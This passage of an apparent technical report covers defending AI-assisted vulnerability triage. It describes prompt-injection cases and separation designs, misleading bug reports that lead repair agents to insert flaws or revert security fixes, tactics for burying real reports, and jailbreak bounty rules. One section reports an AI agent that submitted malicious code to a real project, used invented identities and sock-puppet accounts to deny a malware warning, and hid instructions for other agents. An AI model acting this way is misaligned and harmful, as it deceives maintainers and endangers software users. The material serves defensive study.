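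They also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. In their demonstration, a database of job applicants contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the main agent both treated the instruction as data. But the main agent then copied a summary containing the instruction into a request to a third agent, which trusted the whole request and sent the email. A triage system has the same weakness if the agent that reads reports writes a summary for another agent that runs tests or answers reporters.

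Multi-CaMeL, an improved version of CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

Other successors address different gaps. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes how CaMeL can leak a little information when a program skips a step, because the interpreter doesn't mark what the skipped step would have changed. The leak could reveal a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a private report exists, but copying a whole report would take many runs.

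### A false verdict in a valid format

Suppose a triage plan closes a report if the reader returns "invalid" and otherwise alerts a maintainer. An injection can't add a third action to this plan, but it can get the report closed by making the reader return "invalid". Separation protects the project's credentials and tools, but it doesn't ensure that the verdict is correct.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that, even with separation, an attacker can still influence what the quarantined model returns. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading reports from the attacks their design is meant to stop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the same problem in a system that ranks job applicants. Using a separate reader for each CV prevents one candidate from discrediting the others, but a candidate can still inflate their own score. They point out that a particularly good-looking CV would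 also raise the score.

The same is true of a false vulnerability report that gets accepted, since a convincing story could have the same effect as an injection. Wrongly closing a real report is more serious. The reporter wouldn't ask for that, but someone else could in a comment or on a linked page. It could also happen by accident if a report about an AI product quotes a hostile instruction for a model to reject what it reads.

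The simplest protection is never to let the model close a report permanently. Reports it judges invalid can go to a slower queue, where a person makes the final decision. This takes some of the maintainers' time, and it works only if they get to the end of the queue.

A second reading can catch some errors. At a base rate of 15 percent, the filter in the earlier example lost 75 of 1,500 real reports and passed 850 of 8,500 false ones. If the team adds a second filter with the same error rates and rejects only the reports that both filters reject, it loses about four real reports but passes 1,615 false ones, nearly twice as many as before, assuming the filters' errors are independent.

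The errors won't be fully independent. Different models often make the same mistakes, as the severity tests showed, and an attacker can write text that works on several models. GitHub's system has a separate AI check for stolen secrets and harmful code in an agent's output, but by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so both may have the same weaknesses. A team should use a second reader from a different developer and hide the first reader's answer from it. The team should still test this setup on manipulated reports before relying on the benefit calculated above.

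The best evidence for a verdict is something the report's wording can't change. A team can require the reader to choose a reason for each "invalid" verdict from a fixed list, and have ordinary software test that reason. If the reason is that a function doesn't exist, the software can search for it in the version given in the report. It should also confirm that the function's name appears in the report, because a manipulated reader could supply a different one. A person has to check verdicts based on reasons such as "intended behaviour", because no search can test them.

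Running the reproducer can also provide such evidence. If the project's program crashes on a clean machine, an injection in the report can't change that result.

### A design for a small project

The table shows a triage design for a hypothetical open-source library with three maintainers who receive about 20 private reports a week. The project asks each reporter to include a script that triggers the flaw. No language model in this design can send messages, change code or close a report.

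| Component | What it reads | What it can write | Worst result if fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake software | The report and its attachments | The untouched original and a cleaned copy | Hidden text reaches the readers |
| Reader A, a language model | One cleaned report and the public code | A form with fixed fields | A false form |
| Reader B, from another developer | The same report and code, but not reader A's form | A form with the same fields | A false form |
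| Test machine, with no network or credentials | The original script and the public code | "Crash", "no crash" or "timed out" | A false result, or an escape if the isolation has a flaw |
| Routing software, with no language model | Both forms and the test result | A label, a place in the queue and one of three standard replies | A real report waits in the slow queue, or a false one goes to the front |
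| Maintainer | The original report first, then everything else | Code, advisories and final decisions | A real report stays closed |
| Release system | Code that a maintainer has approved | New releases | None from triage directly, since they share no files or credentials |

The form contains the number of the affected file, a line number, a type of flaw, a verdict of "plausible" or "invalid", and a reason from a list. The routing software rejects any form with other content. It then follows three rules:

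1. If the project's program crashed in the test, the report goes to the front of the queue, whatever the readers returned.
2. If it didn't crash but at least one reader returned "plausible", the report goes to the normal queue.
3. If it didn't crash and both readers returned "invalid", the report goes to the slow queue. The standard reply tells the reporter that no person has made a decision yet.

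An injection can't extract passwords here because the readers have none and the form has no place for one. Even an injection that fools both readers can't hold back a report of a real flaw if the report's script crashes the program. But many serious flaws don't cause a crash. A mistake in checking passwords, for example, might let an attacker in without any visible error. If both readers reject a report of such a flaw, a maintainer has to find it in the slow queue.

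Suppose 12 of the 20 weekly reports end up there. At five minutes each, a maintainer can check them all in an hour. Full reviews would take at least 18 hours at curl's lowest figure of 1.5 person-hours per report. Five minutes is enough to notice a plausible claim but not to disprove one, so the maintainer should move any report they are unsure about to the normal queue. Audit samples can show how many real reports still get closed.

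The design is somewhat less convenient because the readers can't write summaries for the maintainers or ask the reporter questions. They also can't compare a report with earlier private ones, but the routing software can suggest a duplicate when two forms list the same file and type of flaw. A maintainer should confirm the match, since a manipulated reader could list the wrong file.

The companies that run the two models also receive every private report. A project should choose providers that agree not to keep the text or train on it, as HackerOne requires of its model providers. It should also keep its own logs of what each model received and returned. David C expects attackers to need several tries before an injection works, so a series of rejected forms may give the maintainers an early warning.

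## Submissions meant to bury a real flaw or plant a harmful fix

A sender can also mislead a triage team without giving the team's model any instructions. Someone who profits from a flaw can try to keep it open by sending reports and comments that each look ordinary. Someone who wants to add a new flaw to a project can request the harmful change in what looks like a bug report. Taking away the model's tools and passwords doesn't prevent either attack, because the attacker needs only a wrong verdict or a bad patch.

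It is hard to tell how often people bury reports on purpose, because a successful attempt leaves a long queue or a mistaken closure. Both also happen by accident. For example, Apple's cap on open reports unintentionally blocked findings from Bynario.

### Four ways to keep a flaw open

The simplest way to bury a real flaw is to flood the queue while the report of it waits. The team in the earlier example receives 100 reports a week and reads 50 at random. If an attacker adds 400 junk reports, each report's chance of being read drops from 50 to 10 percent. If the team instead read reports in order of arrival, the same 400 would delay everything submitted after them by eight weeks but wouldn't affect reports submitted earlier.

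A flood also makes every report look less promising. In this example, the confirmed rate falls from 15 to 3 percent. Based on curl's old rewards, an hour's review of a low-severity claim paid for itself only if at least 14 percent of claims were confirmed, so a team that followed that rule would stop reading low-severity claims.

An attacker can bury a real report with fewer false ones by flooding only its category. Elastic's system is stricter with categories that have a low acceptance rate. If a system like this updated those rates automatically, each false report would make it stricter with the real one.

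An attacker can also bury a flaw by reporting it first in a weakened form. They describe the fault but leave out what makes it dangerous, such as a way for an outsider to reach it, and the team closes the report as an ordinary bug. When an honest researcher later sends the full version, a duplicate check matches it to the closed report and closes it too. The maintainers might still fix the bug or notice the danger, so this tactic makes sense mainly when someone else is likely to report the flaw soon.

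If the real report is public, the attacker can dispute it from several accounts, claiming in each comment that they failed to reproduce the flaw or that the reporter misread the code. A tired maintainer may mistake these comments for agreement among independent people. Outsiders can't see private reports, so the method suits public trackers like curl's.

The attacker can also describe a dangerous flaw as harmless. A report might present a broken access check as confusing behaviour in an unusual set-up, a category that many policies exclude. The misleading account stays on file, and later readers or a triage model that searches past decisions may rely on it.

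| Method | What the attacker must know | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Which queue or category a report of the flaw would enter | Arrival times by component, account ages, shared wording |
| Weak version first | The flaw, and roughly how the team matches duplicates | A closed report with a better-supported "duplicate" behind it |
| Disputes from several accounts | That the report exists, and enough about the code to argue | Account creation dates, comment times, edit histories |
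| Harmless description | The flaw, and what the project's policy excludes | A gap between the effect described and the effect in a test |

None of these records proves intent, because honest people who run the same AI tools on the same code also send similar reports at the same time.

### Reports that ask for a harmful fix

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tested misleading bug reports on an AI agent that reads reports and writes patches. They used a small open model to write 51 reports about private copies of five Python projects, including the web framework Django. They gave the reports to SWE-agent, an open-source repair system, running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the 51 patches did what the attacker wanted.

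| Aim of the report | Reports | Achieved the aim | Caught by the best filter | Caught by the filter or by patch review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste work | 13 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Attack the test system, for example to leak its secrets | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Insert insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Undo a security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 35 |

The best filter was OpenAI's o4-mini, which read each report before the agent did and flagged anything suspicious. The last column adds GitHub Copilot's review of the finished patch and counts any remark about security. Copilot marked only one of those remarks as high-confidence, and a person would still have to read the others and act on them. The projects' own tests helped little, since 35 of the 51 patches caused no new failures.

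In one report, the submitter complained that a recent Django security fix had broken legitimate web pages, and asked for the old behaviour back. The agent removed the protection, and the change passed two filters as well as Copilot's review and a code scanner.

The costs favour the attacker. Writing a report cost about $0.0003 in computing, checking it with the best filter cost $0.0027, and attempting a repair cost $0.87. An attacker who spends $1 on misleading reports could therefore trigger almost $3,000 in attempted repairs, not counting the time people spend reviewing the patches.

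An experienced developer and a security specialist found the reports plausible at first glance. A person could have rejected most of them on closer inspection, but the realistic reports meant to waste time and the requests to undo a fix were harder to recognize.

### Patches that fix one bug and add another

A patch that doesn't fix the reported bug may fail the project's tests, so Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, started from reports of real bugs. They kept the true description and mixed in false details that led the agent to add vulnerable code to its patch. That code ran only on a particular input, which the project's tests never supplied.

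They tried this on 300 bugs with twelve combinations of repair agent and model. Among the patches that fixed the original bug, between 71 and 91 percent also contained the flaw, depending on the combination. The combination with the 91 percent rate fixed only 11 percent of the bugs, so only about 10 percent of its attempts both fixed the bug and added the flaw. As a share of all attempts, the attack worked best against SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which fixed 45 percent of the bugs and added the flaw in 87 percent of those fixes, or about 39 percent of attempts.

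In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 750 misleading descriptions, five for each of 150 real bugs, and designed them to work on any model. Across GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R, an average of 51.7 percent of attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the intended flaw. A working fix did not show that the report was honest, because the models fixed the real bugs about as often from the misleading descriptions as from the honest ones. GPT-5-Mini fixed them slightly more often from the misleading descriptions, perhaps because those contained more guidance.

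When Trad and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' earlier attack on the same three models, it succeeded only 19 to 26 percent of the time. They had to reconstruct much of the attack's text, and Chen and colleagues had refined the original against particular agents, so the drop doesn't show that these models are harder to mislead.

Trad and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 descriptions that had worked on all three models. It wrote a working patch with the flaw in 85 percent of cases. They had selected the most effective descriptions, so this isn't a general success rate, but a stronger coding model offered little protection against them. They suspect that models that follow instructions better may be easier to mislead in this way.

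### Why detectors find nothing wrong

Requests to add a helper function, restore an old behaviour or skip a check are ordinary in software work. Such a request is harmful only because of the code it applies to, for example when the old behaviour was the vulnerability. A detector that looks for hostile language or hidden commands misses the request because it contains neither.

Chen and colleagues tried a detector trained to recognize harmful language. It was right about half the time and had an F1 score of zero, meaning it recognized essentially none of the misleading reports. A filter for unusual wording did worse than guessing, because a language model had smoothed the added text into natural prose. In the test by Przymus and colleagues, Meta's Llama Guard models, which are meant to detect malicious intent, flagged none of the 51 reports. Its Prompt Guard models, which are meant to detect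 prompt injection, flagged three.

A general language model does better when it is told what to look for. Trad and colleagues asked four models to judge the descriptions, first with a plain question and then with a list of warning signs, such as invented functions or weakened checks, and average accuracy rose from 44.5 to 62.3 percent. If the test set consisted of the 150 original descriptions and the 750 misleading ones, flagging everything would have been 83 percent accurate. On the same assumption, the published scores imply that the models given the list caught about 55 percent of the misleading descriptions and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the originals.

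Access to the patch also helps, but not enough. The models averaged 65.9 percent accuracy when given the description, the finished patch and the results of automatic code scanners. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8 percent.

Trad and colleagues sampled 600 misleading cases that this combined check had missed and used GPT-5.4 to sort the judges' explanations. In 359 cases, the judge had accepted the dangerous code as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an open statement of malicious intent, which no competent attacker would include. One description contained requests for an option to skip certain checks and for code that wrote fingerprints of the machine's secrets to disk. The judge found the option reasonable and missed that the second request was unrelated to it.

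### From repair to triage

The success rates don't carry over directly to triage, because these experiments measured patches rather than triage verdicts. An attacker who wants a report closed needs only one wrong verdict, which may be easier to get than working code with a hidden flaw. But a triage model that can read the code and run a reproducer has evidence that the attacker doesn't control.

Like a repair agent, a triage model learns from the report what is supposed to be wrong, and may then look only at the code the report mentions. Someone who wants a flaw to seem harmless can therefore write a report that points to a part of the program where it is harmless.

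The results for time-wasting reports are the most relevant to flooding. All 13 used up repair work, and the best filter caught two. It also flagged three of 100 ordinary reports from a real project. If one report in a thousand were misleading, the filter would wrongly flag about 64 ordinary reports for each misleading one it caught. A person should therefore review the reports it flags, as with those flagged by injection detectors.

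A harmful patch remains in the project's history, where someone may later notice it, but a wrongly closed report leaves only its text and a short explanation. The team therefore depends on good records to find the mistake.

### The agent that pressed a maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that an AI agent had argued with a maintainer from several accounts without instructions to do so. Arguing this way used to take a person's time and patience.

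AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet across ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

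The most serious run lasted more than 34 hours. Willison (2026) reproduces the main events from AISI's technical report:

1. Mythos 5 searched GitHub and found a real open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge.
2. It submitted a code change that it presented as a fix for a crash. The change contained malicious code.
3. It wrote to both maintainers under invented identities and hid instructions for other AI agents in an issue.
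4. A person warned publicly that the change contained malware. Mythos 5 denied it.
5. A second account under its control then announced that it had reviewed the code and found no malware. Mythos 5 had planned to post this a few minutes after its own denial so that it would look independent, and it publicly thanked the second account for the verification.

Mythos 5 also rewrote the record of its code changes when challenged, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

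Mythos 5 was trying to plant a flaw, but in its last two steps it also tried to bury a warning that was in effect a valid security report, by disputing it from two accounts. The attempt failed because people examined the code, including a member of the public who suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

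In another run, an agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AI agents' accounts can therefore build up a history, which makes account age a weaker sign of honesty.

The incident shows that an agent can apply this kind of pressure, but not how often one would in ordinary use. AISI had switched off filters that the public versions of these models have. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the rules, though AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the instructions were sufficient.

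It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

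### Keeping a buried report within reach

A team can limit the damage from a false duplicate by linking reports and never deleting them. Each report in a linked group keeps its own text, reproducer and sender, so a maintainer can see what the later ones add.

When a stronger report arrives, the team should reopen the whole group. Suppose a report in March describes a crash that only an administrator can cause, and the team closes it as an ordinary bug. In June somebody shows that any visitor can cause the same crash. If the software copies the March verdict, it will close the June report as an ordinary bug too. Reopening the group lets a maintainer compare the two reports and check whether anyone reported the wider danger in between.

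An attacker could abuse this rule by repeatedly sending supposedly stronger reports to reopen old cases. The trigger should therefore be something the team can test, such as a reproducer that works with fewer privileges or has a worse effect. A higher claimed severity isn't enough, since making the claim takes no effort.

Similarly, an objection in the comments on a report can prompt another test, but the number of people who object shouldn't count as evidence. A maintainer can ask each objector for the version, settings and output from their failed attempt to reproduce the flaw. That output could also be faked, so the maintainer should repeat the decisive test before closing the report.

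To limit the effect of flooding, the team can reserve some reading time for reports picked at random, regardless of their triage score. An attacker can't influence which reports are picked, but can lower each report's chance by sending more of them. Suppose 500 reports are waiting: 400 from an attacker using 20 accounts, and one each from 100 honest people. If the team picks ten reports a week at random, each report has a 2 percent chance of being picked that week. Over 26 weeks, its chance of being picked at least once is 41 percent if the queue stays the same size and mix.

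Picking senders at random and then reading one report from each works better. With 120 senders, an honest person's report has an 8.3 percent chance of being read each week, or about 90 percent over the same 26 weeks. The attacker would need 400 accounts instead of 20 to dilute this draw as much as the first.

Counting reports by component can expose a targeted flood. If a component normally receives two reports a week and they arrive independently, eight or more in one week should happen by chance about once in 900 weeks. A project that watches 40 such components would get a false alarm roughly every 23 weeks. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent, because honest reports also come in bursts.

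The team should therefore look harder at a component when it receives a burst of reports about it. Closing the whole batch would help an attacker who sent it to bury a real flaw. One maintainer can set the new reports aside for a few hours, read the older ones about the same component, and check the code for a serious flaw that the flood might be hiding. This won't catch an attacker who sends a few well-made reports over several months. Przymus and colleagues warn that such low-volume submissions get past rate limits and raise few suspicions.

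They also recommend recording which report led to each AI-written patch, which agent wrote it, and what the filters and tests returned. If a report later turns out to be malicious, the team can find every change that came from it. They suggest project rules for the repair agent as well, such as never undoing a security fix, but haven't tested whether such rules work. It is safer to have ordinary software compare each patch with the list of past security fixes and send any that overlap to a person.

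A reviewer can also remove any added code that the reported bug doesn't seem to require and rerun the tests. If the bug stays fixed, the extra code needs its own justification. In the request for an option to skip checks, this would have separated the useful option from the code that recorded the machine's secrets.

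## Triage of reports about the behaviour of AI models

AI developers also receive reports of flaws in a model's behaviour. A report may describe a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, or an agent that emailed a user's files to a stranger because it followed instructions on a web page. There is often no faulty line of code, since the behaviour comes from the model's training and from the instructions and filters around it. The behaviour may also appear in one run and not in the next.

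Without code to inspect, a triager has to compare the behaviour with what the developer intended. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about a system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw can therefore depend on the policy. Microsoft, for example, doesn't class extracting a model's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) as a vulnerability, although it looks like a leak, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

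### What the developers' programmes accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods found 96 AI vendors with no channel for reporting flaws, not even a security email address, and seven more that refuse reports about AI flaws.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all accept reports, but under different rules. The table compares Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026; the safety bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026); the programme that Google announced in October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025); and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026.

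| Programme | What it pays for | What happens to jailbreaks and harmful content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Out of scope; reporters use a separate email address | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept |
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of its proprietary information | Jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from private campaigns | An injection must work at least 50% of the time |
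| Google | Security and abuse flaws in its AI products | Reporters use the feedback tool inside each product | The tool records the model version and the user's context |
| Microsoft Copilot | Flaws with a security effect on customers | Unpaid; reporters use the same portal and select "AI derived harm" | The conversation's ID, and reproduction on the latest version |

Microsoft pays much more for reports with good evidence. For a critical flaw that manipulates Copilot's answers, it pays up to $8,000 for a complete report and $800 for an incomplete one.

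News reports seemed to disagree about whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed them as excluded, while heise's *Google* noted that an injection qualifies if the victim can't see it and it changes their account. The two reports are consistent if Google judges an injection by its effect. Microsoft similarly excludes injections that have no security effect on anyone but the attacker.

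Developers pay for jailbreaks in separate programmes. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, and OpenAI's private campaigns have covered biological risks. Invitation-only programmes limit the number of reports and can attract good ones. Google received just over 70 reports from its first invitation-only hacking event for AI and paid more than $400,000 in rewards, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

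With so many channels, a valid report can easily reach the wrong one. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. OpenAI's teams may move a report between the safety and security programmes. But if a triager follows the rules and closes a jailbreak report as out of scope, and nobody forwards it, the company misses a real flaw.

Closing whole groups of reports carries a similar risk. Anthropic warned in its May policy that it would probably close new reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates if a broader fix already under way would cover them. This saves work, but some of those reports may describe a flaw that the fix doesn't cover, so the team should rerun the reports' reproducers once the fix is ready.

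OpenAI says its Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams triage reports, but doesn't say whether they use models. Anthropic's policy, Microsoft's Copilot rules and Google's announcement don't mention using models for triage either. Anthropic's programme runs on HackerOne, which sells AI triage, but the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic uses it.

### Rating a jailbreak

Severity is clearest when an attack makes an agent act. Microsoft rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and as "important", one level lower, if the victim has to click. For reports of harmful content, Microsoft decides only whether they are in scope and doesn't rate their severity.

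In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. It adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- On how many kinds of task does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The result is a score from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools provide scores 0, regardless of the other answers. Reviewers may raise the score but not lower it.

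A rating on this scale can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw. In December 2021, before other tools could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0. A jailbreak can also become more severe when someone publishes it, because attackers can then easily obtain it. A team that uses the scale should therefore date each rating and recheck it if the report waits long.

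The scale covers only hacking and is still a draft. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would also be a poor fit for behaviour that does a little harm to many people. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted gave the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It may look minor in one conversation but serious across society. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask for separate ratings of harm to individuals and to society.

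### A standard form for flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three recommendations, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes. People reporting flaws would use a common template, adapted from software security, with the details a developer needs to reproduce and sort the flaws. Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. A coordination centre would track known flaws and what developers did about them, because an attack on one model often works on others.

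FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, turns the template into an online form. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter used a website, the API directly, or another company's product. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text.

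The new form has up to 30 fields, six of them required: the reporter (who may remain anonymous), the system, the type of flaw, its effects, the time and a description. Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, a session ID that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs, statistical evidence, supporting files, and whether the flaw is already public. A short form encourages people to report, but for behaviour that appears only sometimes, the most useful fields are optional, so a reporter may leave out both the steps and the success rate.

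*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the reporting system at launch as a working demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to using the form. Microsoft's Copilot rules still direct reporters to the company's own portal. Longpre and colleagues leave the system's effect on triage speed to future research.

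The form could also worsen flooding because it lets a reporter send one report to many developers at once. This helps when a jailbreak works on all their models, but a junk report sent to 12 developers takes up the time of 12 triage teams. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse this feature if it lacks proper access controls.

### Reproducing behaviour that occurs only sometimes

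A reproducer for a software flaw usually works every time or not at all, but a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one failed rerun is weak evidence against the report. If the behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the probability that it will not appear in any of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, a team needs

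*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that ten reruns miss it | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A team that reruns each attack ten times, and closes the report if no run succeeds, will wrongly close about one in nine reports of behaviour that occurs 20 percent of the time, and most reports of behaviour that occurs 5 percent of the time. The team can save work by stopping at the first success. With a limit of 14 runs, checking a report of behaviour that occurs 20 percent of the time takes about five runs on average, although a false report always takes all 14.

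Seeing the behaviour once confirms that it can happen but not how often. OpenAI's 50 percent rule depends on that frequency, and its announcement doesn't specify how many attempts OpenAI makes to measure it. Suppose a triager makes ten attempts and accepts an injection that works at least five times. An injection with a true success rate of 60 percent would fail this test 17 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 30 percent would pass it 15 percent of the time. With 100 attempts and a pass mark of 50, the first would fail less than 2 percent of the time and the second would almost never pass.

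Requiring a minimum success rate keeps out flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An injection that works 5 percent of the time will hijack about 50 agents if an attacker sends it to 1,000 people. If a jailbreak works 20 percent of the time, an attacker who can retry it needs only 14 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, the same number a triager needs to reproduce it. Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules set no minimum rate.

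Reporters should say how many times they tried, because a single screenshot may show a lucky result. If someone tries 100 different prompts, each with a 2 percent chance of working, at least one will probably work, and the reporter may send only that one. Ten reruns of it would all fail 82 percent of the time, even though the reporter was honest, because the prompt is no more likely to work than the other 99.

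A conversation ID lets the developer look up its own record of what the model did. The developer can then identify an invented transcript in minutes and confirm a rare event without rerunning the model. The record doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, and someone who uses the model through another company's product may have no ID to send.

The formula also assumes that every rerun has the same chance of reproducing the behaviour. If the behaviour depends on something the triager hasn't copied, such as the user's saved memories or a connected calendar, even 299 reruns may miss it. If repeated reruns don't reproduce the behaviour, the triager should ask about the reporter's set-up before closing the report.

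### When the model changes before the rerun

Developers often update a model while a report is waiting for triage, and users may not be able to tell which version they used. The filters around a model can change separately. Anthropic, for example, says it may adjust the classifiers that block dangerous requests to Claude Fable 5. A triager therefore needs the date and time of the original conversation to work out which model, instructions and filters were in use.

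Suppose a reporter finds that a calendar invitation makes an assistant forward private invoices in 4 of 20 attempts. The developer updates the model, and the attack then fails in all 20 reruns. The flaw may still be there, because 4 successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 6 percent. At that rate, the attack would fail in all 20 reruns 29 percent of the time even if the update had changed nothing.

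The best test is to run the attack on both the old and new versions. If it works only on the old version, the update probably stopped this particular attack, but the triager should still try a few rewordings because the weakness may remain. If it fails on both, the triager has probably missed some condition, or the behaviour is rarer than the reporter thought. This test requires the developer to keep old versions of the model and its filters, at least until the team has dealt with the reports about them.

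Microsoft requires a reported Copilot flaw to be reproducible on the latest version, but doesn't specify whether that means the latest version when the reporter sent the report or when Microsoft tests it. If it means when Microsoft tests it, an honest report can be disqualified because Copilot changed while the report was in the queue. It would be fairer to judge the report against the version available on the day it arrived, and record separately whether the flaw still exists.

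### Reports that have to contain an attack

An honest report of a prompt injection has to quote the injection, so a team that closes every report a detector flags will close mostly valid ones. Suppose 100 people report injections, and one of them has added a second injection aimed at the triage model. A detector that recognizes 90 percent of injections will flag about 90 of the reports. Closing them all would discard about 89 honest reports to stop one attack.

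The triage model's own safeguards can cause the same problem. Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to block some activities, including bug bounties, until it could limit access to trusted users.

A safer approach is to keep the attack text away from the triage model altogether. For the calendar report, this could work as follows:

1. Intake software saves the invitation unchanged as an attachment, which no model with access to tools or other reports may open.
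2. The reporter fills in a form with fixed choices and numbers: the product, the time, where the attack text sits, what the agent did, and how many attempts worked.
3. The triage model reads only the form. It suggests a priority and picks a test from a list.
4. Test software delivers the invitation to an isolated copy of the assistant, with the same model version, instructions and filters but an invented user, fake invoices and no connection to the internet.
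5. The software counts how many runs send a fake invoice to a simulated outside address. It then repeats the test with a harmless invitation.
6. A maintainer or safety engineer receives the form, both counts and a warning that the attachment contains an attack.

The form has no free text because the reporter writes both the description and the attack, and could hide an instruction in either. If none of the choices fits an unusual flaw, a person can read the report, or a model without tools can fill in the form, as in the separation designs described earlier. The reporter can still lie on the form, but the lie can't change the count in step 5. The harmless invitation shows whether the assistant sometimes forwards invoices without any attack.

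Jailbreaks are harder to test this way because software can't easily recognize a harmful answer. A team can use another model as a judge, but the judge's mistakes add up over many runs. If it wrongly calls 2 percent of harmless answers harmful, 59 runs with no harmful answer will still produce at least one false success 70 percent of the time. A person should therefore read the answers the judge marks as harmful before the team accepts the report. The judge also needs the same isolation as the assistant, because the answers it reads may repeat the attack text.

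A few reports involve evidence that the team may not lawfully hold. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even for someone reporting that a model produced them. Microsoft's security team doesn't accept such reports and refers people to other channels. FLARE-AI asks about this material at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety organizations advised Longpre and colleagues that the prompts and images should go to the authorities, while the flaw report should identify only the model and the type of problem.

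## Auditing closed reports and hearing appeals

Nobody does further work on a closed report, so a valid one closed by mistake can stay hidden for years. Dudley and Burke (2024), in *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw*, interviewed a former Microsoft engineer who says he warned the company in 2017 about a flaw that exposed its customers. He was an employee, not an outside reporter, and he says his colleagues agreed that the flaw was "a huge issue" but not that they should fix it quickly. In 2020 it became known that Russian hackers had used the flaw to break into American government agencies. An audit should therefore check both whether the team believed a report and what it did in response.

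### Rechecking a random sample

The most direct check is an audit sample, in which a person picks closed reports at random and assesses them again. Suppose a system closed 5,000 reports automatically, and a person rechecks 300 of them and finds no missed report. If a share *p* of the closed reports were real, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5 percent when

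*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

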